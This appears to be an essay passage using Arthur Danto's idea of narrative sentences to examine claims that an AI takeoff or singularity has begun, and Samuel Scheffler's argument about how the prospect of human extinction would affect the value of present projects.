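An event's place in a story depends on what comes afterwards. The philosopher Arthur Danto made this point in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) with the sentence "The Thirty Years War began in 1618". The sentence is about 1618, when rebels in Prague threw the emperor's officials out of a window, but nobody could have known then that it was true, because the war lasted until 1648. Danto called this a narrative sentence, meaning one that refers to at least two events at different times but describes only the earliest.

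Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens, including what people are thinking, and records it as it happens. The record for 1618 would contain every blow and every thought, but not the beginning of the Thirty Years War. Similarly, the chronicler could record that Jones planted a rose, but not that he planted a prize-winning rose, because that description depends on a later event. Van den Akker explains in *Knowledge and Narrative* that looking back from a later time is therefore a condition of historical knowledge rather than a handicap.

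Many everyday statements have the same structure. Haddock, in *Danto's Dialectic*, notes that Danto counts every statement about causes among them, such as the statement that striking a match caused it to light. The structure also appears outside human history. *What did Danto show?* borrows a case from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. When a population of animals splits in two, nobody can tell whether a new species has begun, because that depends on what happens to the two groups over many generations.

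Sam Altman's claim that "the takeoff has started" is also a narrative sentence, although it is in the present tense, because it can be true only if a takeoff follows. The claim might turn out to be correct, but anyone who makes it now is making a forecast, like someone in Prague in 1618 who announced that a thirty-year war had begun.

A singularity would make many new descriptions of earlier events true. If one happened in 2040, it would become true that I. J. Good had described it 74 years in advance, and that people born in 1990 were about fifty when it came. This would not change what happened in 1966 or 1990. In the same way, a woman becomes a grandmother when her daughter has a child, even if she is asleep on another continent at the time.

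The older descriptions would also remain true. The rebels would still have thrown the officials out of the window, and Snow would still have persuaded the parish to take the handle off the pump. The exceptions are descriptions that implicitly refer to everything up to the speaker's own time. People could truly say in 1920, but no longer by 1945, that the war of 1914 was the deadliest in European history. In the same way, a singularity might mean that the Industrial Revolution was no longer the greatest change since farming, but it would not alter the facts about the spinning machines, the factory towns or the thirtyfold rise in incomes.

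Danto concluded more broadly that we can't completely describe an event, because that would mean locating it "in all the right stories" and we don't know what will happen next. He was arguing against philosophies of history that assign events their final meaning before history is over. The claim that everything so far will turn out to be a minor prelude does this. Haddock points out, however, that historical knowledge may require knowing what came later without requiring that one live later, so someone who could foresee the future could also write its history. Danto therefore needs a separate reason to think that nobody can foresee the future, and Popper's argument about future discoveries would be one.

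Successors might leave us out of their stories, or treat human history as what Simon calls a dissociated past and tell it only to explain who they no longer are. Either choice would affect which truths about our past they told, but not whether those truths held. A successor that wanted to know where it came from would need at least a few of them.

### If nobody comes after us

Extinction is different because it would remove the people to whom the past could be relevant. Our actions would still have effects. The air would hold extra carbon dioxide for many thousands of years, and a few spacecraft would keep drifting away from the sun. Evidence of the past would survive in rocks and ruins, but nobody would be left to use it, learn from it or tell stories about it unless another civilisation arose here or arrived from elsewhere. Forethought puts the chance that another species would eventually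 build a civilisation on Earth at more than half, provided most other mammals survived. If none did, there would still be a roughly even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. These are one philosopher's guesses about events nobody has observed. If they are about right, the chance that this part of the universe would stay empty is only one in four.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked how the prospect of extinction would affect us now. By "afterlife" he meant the lives of other people after one's own death. He imagined knowing that you would live to a normal age, but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after you died. Scheffler thought that most people would be deeply shaken and would lose interest in much of what they now do. Looking for a cure for cancer would seem pointless if it was likely to take decades, and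 so might reforming a country's institutions or writing its history.

Because this case also involves the early deaths of people we love, Scheffler turned to a second one, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for twenty-five years. Nobody dies early in this case, but humanity ends when the last people reach the end of their lives. Scheffler expected much the same despair. We manage to live with knowing that everyone now alive will die, yet we might not manage if we knew that no one would be born after us. In that respect, he argued, the existence of strangers who haven't been born yet matters more to us than our own survival.

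This is a conjecture about how people would react, and it is more convincing for medical research, which aims at a result that only later people can enjoy, than for a meal with friends. In a reply printed in the same book, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that music, friendship and relief from pain would keep much of their value for the people who had them. The date of extinction also seems to matter, since humanity will almost certainly die out some day and hardly anyone gives up medical research for that reason. Scheffler discusses the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding, which most of us find funny. It is reasonable for the date to matter, at least for projects whose point lies in their results, because an end billions of years away leaves time for nearly any project to succeed and an end in thirty years does not.

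People in Scheffler's examples are depressed because they know what will happen. As Kahane argued, a surprise extinction would take no value from what people had already done. But it would make a difference to unfinished work. If a researcher had spent the last ten years of her life on a drug that was nearly ready, it would become true that she had worked on a cure nobody would ever take. This is a narrative sentence, and it is sad even if she never had reason to suspect it.

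Whether a singularity would have the same effect depends on who came after it. If humanity survived, that would meet Scheffler's condition. If machines replaced us, some of our projects could still go on. An unfinished proof, for example, needs only someone who wants to finish it. Other projects, such as cancer research, need people, because minds without bodies would have no patients to treat, even if they understood every paper on the disease.
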